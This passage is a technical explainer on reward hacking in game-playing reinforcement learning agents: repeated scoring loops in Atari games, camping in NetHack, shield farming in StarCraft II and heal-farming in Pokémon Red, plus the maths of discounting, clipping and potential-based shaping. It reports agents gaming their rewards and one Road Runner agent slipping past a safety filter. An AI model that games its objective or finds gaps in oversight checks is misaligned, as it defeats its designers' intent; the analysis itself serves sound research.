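The agent can treat game over differently for score and novelty because a return is a sum, so it can estimate the two parts separately. At game over, the score estimate leaves out the value of what comes next, while the novelty estimate includes the value of the next game's first screen. Points the agent could score after restarting therefore don't count, but the chance of finding a new room in a later game does.

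The restart cycle is much less of a threat to the novelty estimate, because the bonus for the first key fades with repetition. This depends on the kind of bonus. Burda and colleagues also tested one that rewards the agent when it fails to predict the next screen. In Montezuma's Revenge, that agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms and averaged 400 points. Because of sticky actions, it could never predict whether its next step would take it through the doorway, so it kept earning the bonus. The agent was stuck in a loop, but it was repeating it for the bonus instead of points and didn't need to die.

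To test whether novelty should count across games, Burda and colleagues first trained agents on the novelty bonus alone. Agents whose return continued past game over found more rooms and scored more points than agents whose return stopped there. One run found 21 of the 24 rooms. In the best setting, four of the five runs reached a top score of 6,700. The agents scored points without being rewarded for them because they had to pick up keys and open doors to see anything new.

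When the researchers added the score reward, the agent still found more rooms if novelty rewards counted past game over, but the difference was smaller and the average score was about the same. They suggest that the score reward already helps the agent keep useful behaviors. Estimating the two rewards separately brought no advantage when both estimates stopped at game over. Separate estimates are useful mainly because they can have different endpoints and discount factors.

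With discount factors of 0.999 for the score and 0.99 for novelty, the full method averaged 8,152 points after about two billion frames, or more than a year of continuous play. The same training algorithm without a bonus averaged 2,497, and the average human score was 4,753. In a separate experiment with 32 games running in parallel, one run visited all 24 rooms and finished the first level once, with a best score of 17,500. All of the agents' runs used sticky actions.

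These scores don't show that separate endings prevented deliberate restarts, because Burda and colleagues did not compare their agent with one whose score reward continued past game over. The agent also rarely got through the last two doors. They found that the bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh the points the agent could earn by using them early, so it finished the level only when it happened to save enough keys.

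### Agents that restart more often

The closest thing to an observed case comes from Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*. They trained agents on six Atari games, not including Montezuma's Revenge, and compared agents whose return continued past game over with agents whose return stopped there. They clipped the rewards and subtracted 1 for each lost life.

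Each trained agent then played for 10,000 decisions, with the game restarting whenever it ended. The table shows the results for DQN, averaged over ten training runs. "Continues" and "stops" indicate whether the agent's return during training continued past game over or stopped there.

| Game | Reward, continues | Reward, stops | Restarts, continues | Restarts, stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 310 | 331 | 77.8 | 29.5 |
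| Pong | 101 | 88 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Space Invaders | 413 | 366 | 24.2 | 12.8 |
| Beam Rider | 211 | 199 | 16.2 | 4.9 |
| Seaquest | 847 | 455 | 24.8 | 10.6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,432 | 1,258 | 54.1 | 32.2 |

Agents trained to treat play as continuing after game over restarted more often in all six games and collected more reward in five. Wan and colleagues found a similar pattern with two other algorithms. Across all 18 combinations of game and algorithm, these agents averaged more restarts in 15 and more reward in 17, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

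In Seaquest, dividing the reward by the number of restarts gives about 34 per game for the agent whose return continued across restarts and 43 for the other, but the first agent played more than twice as many games in the same time. A researcher who reported the score per game, as is usual, could easily conclude that the first agent had learned less.

Wan and colleagues write that such agents "exploit frequent resetting", but they explain this as aggressive play. The agent takes risks that bring in rewards faster but make it lose more often. This differs from losing on purpose to make an early reward available again. An agent that restarted on purpose would probably lose several lives in quick succession, soon after collecting the easy points. The paper reports only totals, which can't distinguish aggressive play from deliberate restarts.

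The experiment was also a poor test of the predicted cycle. With a penalty of 1 for each life and rewards clipped to 1, deliberately losing three lives would cancel out three rewards. Most of these games also offer plenty of rewards without a restart. A better test would use Montezuma's Revenge with no penalty for dying and a discount factor of 0.999, and record how long the agent survives after its last reward in each game.

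If agents did learn the cycle, researchers could penalize them for each restart. Wan and colleagues tried this with simulated robots, which restart when they fall over. For a humanoid robot trained with the soft actor-critic algorithm, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 cut the number of restarts from 215 to 2 in 10,000 steps. Its reward before subtracting the penalty hardly changed, from 7.64 to 7.61 per step. Falling over had therefore brought almost no benefit, and the robot had just settled into a way of moving that made it fall often.

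With the same change, a four-legged robot trained with another algorithm, DDPG, earned about a third less reward and restarted 29 times instead of 21. Wan and colleagues conclude that the penalty for restarting needs tuning and that researchers don't yet know how to choose it.

### What each boundary prevents and costs

| Where the agent's return stops | Can it learn to spend a life for points? | Can it learn to lose the game and replay the start? | Main cost |
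|---|---|---|---|
| At each lost life | no | no | It treats every death as a complete loss |
| At game over | yes | no | It is too cautious with its last life |
| Nowhere | yes | yes, if the early rewards are worth it | Someone may have to set a price for restarting |
| At game over for points, nowhere for novelty | yes | not for points | It needs a bonus that fades with repetition |

In Road Runner, ending the training episode when the agent loses a life removes the incentive to replay Level 1 without the enormous penalty that Saunders and colleagues used. But it would also stop an agent from sacrificing a life when that is the best strategy, as Donkey Kong experts do just before level 22, so the agent would score lower in such games.

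None of these boundaries stops an agent from repeating a loop within a single life, such as punching monkeys in Kangaroo or, apparently, the repeated jump in Q\*bert.

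## NetHack, StarCraft II and Pokémon: repeated scoring in later game-playing agents

Agents also repeat scoring actions within a single life in games far more complex than those on the Atari 2600. In NetHack, StarCraft II and Pokémon Red, researchers rewarded or ranked agents partly on events that are more common than success, such as kills, damage or healing. Agents could score from each of these repeatedly without getting any closer to the goal.

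### NetHack: staying near the entrance

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that the player controls by typing commands. To win, the player has to descend through about 50 levels of monsters and traps, find an amulet and carry it back to the surface, which players call ascending. The dungeon is different in every game, and the player has only one life, so an agent can't sacrifice spare lives for points.

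Ascension, which means winning NetHack, is so rare that an agent rewarded only for it would learn nothing. So researchers usually train agents on the game's score, which goes up when the player kills monsters, collects gold or reaches deeper levels. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition held with NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, "camped" on the early levels and killed monsters there instead of going after the amulet.

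A NetHack score is only loosely related to winning. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that a player can win the game, or "ascend", with as few as 12,200 points, but people who ascend average 6.98 million. The program that won the challenge had a median score of 5,300, or 43 percent of the 12,200-point minimum, yet no program came close to ascending.

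The competition's ranking rules gave teams another reason to keep their programs near the entrance. The organisers ranked programs by number of ascensions, then by median score, then by mean score. Nobody ascended, so the median decided the order. The organisers also rotated the starting character, so each program had to play weak characters, such as the Tourist and the Healer, as well as strong ones like the Valkyrie.

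With invented scores for ten games, six of them with weak characters, the effect looks like this:

| Plan | Each weak character | Each strong character | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone descends | 800 | 20,000 | 800 | 8,480 |
| Everyone stays on level 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Only the strong descend | 2,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 9,200 |

Keeping everyone on the first level beats sending everyone down, even though it cuts the mean score by three quarters. An agent trained to maximise its mean score would send everyone down. The third plan is best, but a team has to work out which characters can survive below the first level.

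Scoring by the median also means that extra points don't count once a game is safely in the upper half. Hambro and colleagues noticed that some programs ended their games after reaching a certain score, to save time for the rest of the 4,096 games in each evaluation. Quitting ended 46 percent of games for the best neural entry and 44 percent for the second-best non-neural entry. In Atlantis, by contrast, the agents kept scoring for as long as they were allowed to play.

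It is less clear how much of the camping the agents learned. Dharna and colleagues write that they learned it, but Hambro and colleagues describe an intentional restriction. The top three programs overall followed hand-written rules. The best neural entry, RAPH, seems to have been confined to the first level, but its neural network controlled only the fighting. Its programmers wrote the rules for exploring, so they probably spotted the incentive themselves. The NetHack results are therefore good evidence that the scoring favoured camping, but weaker evidence than the Atari cases that agents discover such strategies by trial and error.

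Hunger also limits camping, because a character that doesn't explore can easily run out of food. Hambro and colleagues think this is partly why so many characters died after fainting from hunger.

For future contests, they suggest a measure based on achievements, similar to one used in a tournament for human players. If each achievement counts only once, killing more monsters on the first level does not improve an agent's ranking.

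A one-time goal can still have a shortcut. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Klissarov and colleagues in which the agent had to find the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between levels 4 and 9. The researchers also rewarded it for what a language model judged to be progress. The agent succeeded in 40 percent of its games, but on the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which made its character hallucinate, so every monster on the screen kept changing appearance. Eventually a monster next to it looked like the Oracle, and the software counted the task as complete. The agent again had no reason to leave the first level, although this shortcut isn't a scoring loop.

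### StarCraft II: letting shields grow back

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players build armies and fight each other. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) uses its battles to test teamwork. A separate agent controls each soldier on one side, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. The researchers judge a team by its win rate, and running out of time counts as a defeat.

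A win comes too late to be a useful guide early in training, so by default the team also earns reward for damage and kills. *Grounded Answers for Multi-agent Decision-making Problem through Generative World Model* (2024) gives the values:

reward = damage dealt + 10 for each enemy killed + 200 for killing them all

The software then scales the rewards so that the intended maximum is about 20 per battle.

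The Protoss are one of the three races in StarCraft II. Their units have shields that absorb damage before their health does and grow back if nobody attacks for a while. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to exploit this by letting a Protoss unit's shield recover when they could have finished the unit off, then attacking it again. The shield works like the targets in CoastRunners, which the boat could hit again each time they reappeared.

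One of the benchmark's battles sets three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, against five Zealots, which have to get close. A Zealot has 100 points of health and 50 of shield, according to *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022). Killing all five without any regrowth therefore earns

5 × 150 + 5 × 10 + 200 = 1,000

before scaling, so 50 points of damage are worth 1 after scaling. The table compares some other ways to play the same battle.

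| What the Stalkers do | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Kill all five Zealots with no regrowth | 1,000 | 20 |
| Kill four and break the last one's shield once | 690 | 13.8 |
| Kill four and break the last one's shield eight times | 1,040 | 20.8 |
| Do the same, then kill the last one | 1,350 | 27 |

Breaking the last shield eight times and losing when time runs out earns more than an efficient win. Winning at the last moment would earn even more, but it requires good timing, and discounting weakens the incentive. Samvelyan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so a win bonus 100 decisions away, worth 4 after scaling, adds only about 1.5 to the return, while breaking two full shields right away adds 2.

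*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested a training method called MA-Trace on the benchmark, including this same Stalker battle. After a short period of training, its agents won the battle almost every time. Later, their average return rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable. The researchers concluded that the agents were apparently keeping Zealots alive to damage their shields again.

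In Kangaroo, the agents probably never found the way to the joey, so better exploration might have helped. The StarCraft agents had already learned to win before they switched to a loop that earned more reward, and better exploration would presumably have led them to it sooner.

Dharna and colleagues report that the benchmark's designers patched the shield exploit, but they don't describe the patch. The MA-Trace result suggests that the patch didn't completely remove the exploit, since that experiment came two years after the benchmark's publication.

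Samvelyan and colleagues also offer a simpler reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which gives agents no points to collect by repeating actions. But Jakob Foerster, another of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that in early experiments without rewards for damage, the agents ran out of the area where they could control their soldiers. StarCraft's own program then took over and fought the battle competently for them. The researchers fixed this by changing what happens at the boundary. They still recommend the damage-based reward as the default, so that results from different papers are comparable.

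Another option is to subtract reward when an enemy recovers. Breaking a 50-point shield would add 50 and letting it regrow would subtract 50, so the total would depend only on how much health and shield the enemies had left at the end. The same fix works for the climbing reward in Kangaroo. The Stalkers would lose some reward whenever they retreated, which they have to do to beat the Zealots, but they would get it back when they attacked again.

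### Pokémon Red: getting hurt in order to heal

In Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy game, the player travels between towns, catches creatures and battles with them. An agent can make tens of thousands of decisions and still complete only a small part of the story, so researchers add rewards for progress along the way.

In one of the first attempts, Peter Whidden rewarded his agent for seeing unfamiliar screens. He told Dharna and colleagues that the agent left its house and then stopped exploring at a spot in the first town. Moving water, flowers and passers-by kept changing the screen there, and each sufficiently different screen earned a reward. Whidden fixed this by requiring a bigger difference before a screen counted as new.

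Pokémon agents can also get stuck in loops that earn them nothing, which is a failure to learn rather than a way of scoring. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) describes agents that repeat the same actions or keep opening menus, and adds mechanisms to interrupt this behavior.

Whidden later worked with Pleines, Addis and colleagues on *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which describes an agent trained with PPO. The agent earned a reward of 0.005 the first time it reached each map position in an episode, and 2 for each event, such as an important battle or a step in the story. For healing, it earned 2.5 times the fraction of a creature's health that it restored.

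The healing reward has no such limit. Gains in health add to it but losses don't reduce it, so an agent can get hurt, heal and collect the reward again. Restoring one creature from almost no health to full earns nearly 2.5, more than completing an event and as much as visiting 500 new positions.

Agents that started with the creature Bulbasaur found an efficient way to collect healing rewards. In a cave called Mt. Moon, they fought wild Zubats, which drain an opponent's health to restore their own. Bulbasaur has a similar move, so the two kept healing by draining each other in nearly endless battles. When Bulbasaur was close to fainting, the agent went to a Poké Center, which restores all the player's creatures, and collected another healing reward.

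The researchers repeated each experiment five times, with and without the healing reward. They also recorded 30 games played by skilled people. The table gives averages per game and the share of games that reached Cerulean City, the next town after Mt. Moon.

| Player | Heals | Poké Center visits | Reached Cerulean City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirtle agent, healing rewarded | 12.8 | 19.1 | 85% |
| Squirtle agent, healing not rewarded | 1.5 | 0.04 | 91% |
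| Bulbasaur agent, healing rewarded | 399.3 | 88.2 | 0% |
| Bulbasaur agent, healing not rewarded | 8.7 | 0.01 | 26% |
| People | 23.0 | 12.5 | 100% |

The loop probably earned more than the progress it replaced. With the healing reward, the Bulbasaur agents completed about 6.2 fewer events and visited about 2,500 fewer positions than without it. That cost them

6.2 × 2 + 2,500 × 0.005 ≈ 25

in reward, leaving aside a smaller reward for raising creatures' levels. They healed about 390 more times, so each extra heal had to earn only about 0.064 to make up the difference. Restoring 2.6 percent of one creature's health is enough for that.

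The comparison is with agents that Pleines and colleagues trained. An agent that played far better might have earned more by going on, but it would have had trouble learning this from distant rewards. With the discount factor of 0.997, rewards more than several hundred decisions away counted for little, and even the successful agents took about 20,000 decisions or more to reach Cerulean City.

The episode cap should also have favoured progress. Each game started with a limit of 10,240 decisions, and each completed event raised it by 2,048. An agent that stayed in the cave therefore lost playing time as well as event rewards, but most of that extra time was too far in the future to affect its choices.

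The exploit also appeared with starting creatures other than Bulbasaur. In three other experiments, at least one of the five runs produced an agent that fought wild creatures near the first town and returned to the player's mother, who heals the player's creatures for free. Agents that started with Squirtle usually avoided such loops, even though they had the same healing reward, so whether agents learned the loop depended partly on the starting creature's abilities.

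Removing the healing reward stopped the farming and let some Bulbasaur agents reach Cerulean City. It also almost eliminated visits to Poké Centers. When all the player's creatures faint, the game sends the player back to the last center visited, or to the first town if there hasn't been one. This happened to the agents eight to ten times per game on average, and without a recent visit they had to walk the whole way again. Squirtle agents still reached Cerulean City slightly more often without the healing reward, but the share that beat the town's gym leader, Misty, fell from 27 to 7 percent.

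Increasing the reward for exploration didn't balance the rewards either. When Pleines and colleagues multiplied the reward for reaching new positions by ten, the agents avoided battles and menus to save time for walking. Only 4 percent of their games got past Brock, the first gym leader, compared with 99 percent under the original reward.

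## When repeating a section pays more than going on

Whether the Pokémon agents kept healing to collect reward or continued the story depended largely on how much reward each option gave. The same comparison applies to the other cases, but the games differ in how points become available again and what the agent uses up to collect them again.

| Case | What renews the points | Lives per cycle | What ends the loop | What the agent gives up |
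|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | a new Coily hatches after each fall | probably none | the episode cap | the later pyramids |
| Road Runner | dying puts the bird back on Level 1 | one | the last life | lives it could use on later levels |
| Bank Heist | the bonus returns when the car changes level | none reported | probably the game itself, within five minutes | most of the rewards on each level |
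| Kangaroo | monkeys keep coming | none | game over or a lack of reward, within five minutes | the joey and the later levels |
| Atlantis | each wave brings new ships | none on balance | the researchers' time limit | nothing |
| Montezuma's Revenge (predicted) | a new game puts the first key back | all of them | nothing | the rest of the maze |
| NetHack | new monsters appear | none | hunger, or the program quits | the deeper levels |
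| StarCraft II | shields grow back | none | the battle's time limit | sometimes the win |
| Pokémon Red | fights cause new injuries to heal | none | the limit on decisions | most of the story |

Only the loops in Road Runner and Montezuma's Revenge have to use up lives. The others mainly use up time.

### The price of one more cycle

Suppose an agent can either repeat a stretch of a game or go on. Repeating it takes k decisions and pays g points at the end. Let V be the return from going on now, and V′ the return from going on after one more cycle, with the lives and time the agent has left by then. One more cycle pays if

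γᵏ × (g + V′) > V

Without discounting, γ is 1 and this becomes

g > V − V′

An agent should repeat a section if the cycle earns more points than the lives and time it uses up would have earned elsewhere. In the invented Road Runner example, a cycle earned 6,000 points and used up a life. On Level 2, that life would have earned 1,500 points for a clumsy agent and 15,000 for one that had mastered the level, so only the clumsy agent gained by dying.

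If a cycle uses up no lives and the game has no time limit, V′ equals V. Any cycle that earns points is then worth repeating, however few it earns, and an undiscounted agent never has a reason to stop.

An agent can only compare its own estimates of V and V′, which may be badly wrong. In River Raid, a player can shoot a fuel container for immediate points or collect the fuel and play for longer. Toromanoff and colleagues report that agents die quickly because they don't recognise that the fuel is worth collecting. Their estimates account for the points from shooting the container but not for how much doing so lowers V′.

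### How many cycles the lives will buy

Suppose each cycle costs d lives and the game awards a life every T points. A cycle then earns g/T lives on average. If g/T is at least d, the loop can run forever. Otherwise, L spare lives buy about

L / (d − g/T)

cycles. Take an invented game that awards a life every 10,000 points, with a loop that costs one life per cycle:

- **The loop pays 12,000 points.** The agent earns 1.2 lives per cycle and loses one. After five cycles it has one more life than it started with, so it can continue forever.
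- **The loop pays 6,000 points.** The agent earns 0.6 lives per cycle and loses one. Four spare lives buy 4 / (1 − 0.6) = 10 cycles and 60,000 points. If the game awarded no lives, they would buy four cycles and 24,000 points.

As in the Asteroids calculation, breaking even is enough only if luck plays no part.

The Road Runner agents earned no extra lives, so their two spare lives allowed only two cycles. In Q\*bert, the agent probably loses no lives in each cycle, so it needs no extra lives to keep repeating it.

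### Points per decision

Even if an agent can repeat a section forever, doing so gives a higher score over a long game only if it earns more points per decision than going on does.

Suppose an agent can score 10 points every 100 decisions by repeating a section, or 100 points every 400 decisions by going on. Repeating averages 0.1 points per decision and going on averages 0.25. In half an hour, which is 27,000 decisions at the usual rate, the agent scores 2,700 points by repeating or 6,700 by going on.

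This comparison assumes that the agent survives either way. If going on is dangerous and the agent has few lives, it may run out of lives long before it runs out of time, and points per life then matter more.

### What discounting and clipping do to the comparison

A discounted agent values a reward of g after every k decisions at

gγᵏ + gγ²ᵏ + gγ³ᵏ + … = gγᵏ / (1 − γᵏ)

The condition for one more cycle gives the same expression. If the agent loses no lives in a cycle and there is no time limit, V′ equals V, and γᵏ(g + V) > V rearranges to V < gγᵏ / (1 − γᵏ). The agent should keep repeating if the endless loop is worth more than going on.

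For the two ways of playing above, the values are:

| How the agent values rewards | Loop: 10 points every 100 decisions | Progress: 100 points every 400 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Full rewards, γ = 0.99 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| Full rewards, γ = 0.999 | 95 | 203 |
| Clipped rewards, γ = 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.018 |
| Clipped rewards, γ = 0.999 | 9.5 | 2.0 |

With full rewards, repeating the loop and going on have equal value when γ is about 0.995. Below that, the agent prefers the loop even though it scores less than half as much in a long game. As γ approaches 1, the value of each option approaches g / (k(1 − γ)), where g/k is its points per decision, so the agent ranks the options in the same order as their game scores.

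With clipped rewards, repeating the section gives a higher return than going on at every discount factor, because both rewards count as 1 and only their frequency matters. Raising the discount factor γ alone therefore wouldn't stop an agent that trains on clipped rewards from repeating the section.

Toromanoff and colleagues found that their Bowling agent learned to avoid strikes and spares because its rewards were clipped. A series of strikes, the best result in the game, scores 300 points all at once. Clipping reduces that reward to 1, while knocking down a few pins at a time earns 1 each time.

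### Best play, a distorted objective or a stuck agent

The worked examples suggest three explanations for a loop:

- It is best under the scoring rule if no other way of playing scores more with the same lives and time. The scoring rule here includes any rewards that researchers have added.
- It is best only under the training objective if other play scores more, but the loop wins once rewards are discounted or clipped.
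- It is a local optimum if other play would also earn more discounted and clipped reward, but the agent hasn't found it.

| Case | Most likely explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | best under the scoring rule | good: the waves are the whole game |
| StarCraft II | best under the scoring rule | good: agents that could already win seem to have switched to the loop |
| CoastRunners | best under the scoring rule | fair: the loop outscored human players by about 20 percent |
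| NetHack | best under the ranking rule for weak characters | fair: few could survive deeper down |
| Pokémon Red | better than the progress these agents could make | fair: stronger agents might do better by going on |
| Bowling | best only under the training objective | good: clipping reverses the order |
| Montezuma's Revenge | best only if the return continues past game over | a prediction |
| Road Runner | local optimum | good |
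| Q\*bert | local optimum | good, but only because of another bug |
| Kangaroo | local optimum, perhaps with a distorted objective as well | good for the local optimum, a guess for the rest |
| Bank Heist, Krull, Tutankham | a distorted objective or a local optimum | a guess: other play scores far more |
| Elevator Action | unknown | no human record to compare |

The Q\*bert agent was trained without discounting or clipping, so neither can explain its baiting. Baiting also scores less than exploiting the blinking-platform bug, which earned nearly a million points according to Chrabaszcz and colleagues. A baiting agent would need a kill every 0.8 seconds to match that. It is still unclear whether baiting scores less than ordinary play.

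Toromanoff and colleagues list a human record of 2,038,100 points for Road Runner. Even if the game awards an extra life every 200,000 points, that player had about 13 lives and averaged 157,000 points per life. Level 1 is worth about 60,000 points on the most generous reading of players' reports, so an expert would lose points by dying there. This supports Saunders and colleagues' description of the trick as a local optimum. Their agent's rewards were only divided by 100, which doesn't change which policy is best, but discounting may have contributed to its use of the trick.

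In Kangaroo, poor exploration explains why the agents don't find the joey, but reward clipping could also keep them from going back once they do. Suppose an agent that knows the way can either punch a monkey every 75 decisions or rescue the joey every 450. With clipped rewards and γ = 0.99, the punches have a discounted value of about 0.89 and the rescues about 0.011, so the agent might keep punching monkeys. The intervals are invented, and an agent could also punch monkeys on the way up.

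Researchers could settle the uncertain cases fairly easily by taking a recording of a good human game, clipping and discounting its rewards exactly as in training, and comparing the result with the agent's return from a similar starting point. If the human game has the higher return, the agent is stuck at a local optimum. If the agent has the higher return although the human scored more points, the training objective explains the agent's behavior.

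### Matching the remedy to the cause

If repeating a section is the best strategy under the scoring rule, the rule has to change. For NetHack, Hambro and colleagues suggest rewarding each achievement only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a paper on rewards written by language models, notes that a one-time bonus for a milestone can't accumulate, although it can still change which way of playing the agent prefers. Bonuses given at every step are riskier because they can reward the agent for prolonging the episode.

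If the training objective causes the problem, researchers can change the discounting or clipping without changing the game. Machado and colleagues mention agents that divide every reward by the size of the first one they receive. In the worked example, this turns rewards of 10 and 100 into 1 and 10, so progress still earns ten times as much. The agent would still need a discount factor above 0.995 to prefer progress. Unclipped rewards can also distract an agent, as they did in Alien. In Space Invaders, the best agent that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained without clipping hit every mother-ship that crossed the top of the screen.

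An agent stuck at a local optimum needs experience of something better. Demonstrations, varied starting positions and more play can all provide it. Toromanoff and colleagues ran ten copies of Rainbow-IQN that fed experience to one network. With the same number of learning updates but about six times as much play, its score rose from 7,385 to 24,183 in Space Invaders and from 28,015 to 274,491 in Asterix. They suggest that more play may help agents avoid local optima, but they didn't test this on any of the five games with loops.

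A penalty for dying doesn't stop an agent from repeatedly collecting a bonus that reappears on its own, and it can make a safe loop more attractive. For example, an agent might earn 0.25 points per decision by progressing, but lose a life every 1,000 decisions, while a safe loop earns 0.1 points per decision. A penalty of 200 points per life reduces the value of progress to 0.05 points per decision, which is less than the loop earns.

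An episode cap limits how many points a loop can collect, but it doesn't make going on any more attractive.

Blocking one way into a loop works only if the agent can't find another. In Saunders and colleagues' Road Runner experiment, the agent got past the first filter after 16 million frames. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. The filter apparently didn't classify this unusual position as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the filter's training data and retrained it, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Replaying the level still earned points, however, so the agent could still gain by finding gaps in the filter.

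### Added rewards that can't create a loop

Rewards that researchers add to guide an agent can also lead it to repeat the same behaviour. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for progress towards a goal. It rode in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly, instead of reaching the goal.

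In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell published a way to add guidance without this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to the goal. The agent's extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over three moves, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

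The potentials in between cancel out, like the heights in Kangaroo, however many moves the agent makes. If the designer sets the potential to 0 at the end of an episode, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent did. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) explains that this shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

A loop of k moves that returns to s₀ earns (γᵏ − 1)Φ(s₀) in extra reward, which is about 0.06 when γ = 0.99, k = 6 and Φ(s₀) = −1. An agent that repeats this loop forever collects a total of 1, the same as an agent that goes straight to the goal, so repeating the loop brings no advantage.

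In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested what happens without the cancellation. Their agents had to cross a small grid through a single gap in a wall or a line of lava. In one version, an agent got a bonus for every step towards the goal and lost nothing for stepping back, much like the climbing reward that GPT-4o wrote for Kangaroo. Moving back and forth between two squares forever was worth about 2.0 in bonuses, while reaching the goal was worth at most 1, plus the bonuses on the way. None of the 20 agents learned the task with this bonus, but 17 of 20 did when the same distances were turned into a potential.

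The reward suggested earlier for Kangaroo, a constant times the change in height, leaves out the discount factor γ. This adds (1 − γ)Φ to the agent's reward for each decision it spends at potential Φ, which would give it some reason to stay on the top floor instead of finishing the level. Including γ removes that reason.

### Why this can't repair the game's own score

Potential-based rewards don't create profitable loops, but they can't remove one that is already in the score. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these rewards preserve the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best. In the worked example with γ = 0.99, the loop was worth 5.8 and progress 1.8. Giving the starting state a potential of −50 adds 50 to both, so the loop still leads by 4, at 55.8 to 51.8.

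Making later levels look much more promising doesn't help either. Suppose every state on Level 2 has a potential of 1,000 and every state on Level 1 has a potential of 0. Entering Level 2 earns the agent 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 points. But each decision it then spends there costs it 10 points, because 0.99 × 1,000 − 1,000 = −10. Discounted back to the moment of entry, these costs add up to

10 × (0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + …) = 990

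so the agent eventually pays back the whole reward. If it goes back to Level 1 or the episode ends, it pays back the rest at once.

Researchers can remove the loop only by changing which policy is best, and this method is designed not to do that. In StarCraft II, subtracting reward when an enemy's shield regrows changes which policy is best.

Potential-based rewards are more useful against a local optimum. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that they have the same effect as giving certain learning algorithms different initial estimates of each action's value. A good potential can therefore guide an agent towards a reward it would otherwise take very long to find.

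The potential has to follow a route the agent can take. In the lava task, Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that agents without guidance failed mainly because they couldn't find the gap. Their success rate averaged 56 percent over all of training. A potential based on the shortest walkable path raised it to 84 percent, but one based on straight-line distance gave 45 percent, not clearly different from no guidance. For Kangaroo, this suggests measuring the distance to the joey along the floors and ladders.

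The straight-line potential also increased early deaths. In the first 500,000 steps, 53 percent of episodes ended in lava, compared with 23 percent without guidance. The potential was negative until the episode ended and then jumped to 0, so halfway to the goal, a step into the lava brought an immediate reward of about 0.5, while the best safe step brought about 0.12. The potential added the same total reward whether the agent died or reached the goal, but an agent early in training had not yet learned to predict that total. The same could happen in an Atari game if researchers used a negative potential and ended the episode whenever a life was lost.

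Even a potential that follows the right route doesn't guarantee that the agent learns. On the grid with a wall instead of lava, 3 of 10 guided agents that could see only a small area got stuck in loops and never learned, while all 10 agents without guidance did learn. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small reward a negative potential gives for standing still. They shifted the potential so that it penalized standing still, but 2 of 10 agents still got stuck, and the cause remains unknown.
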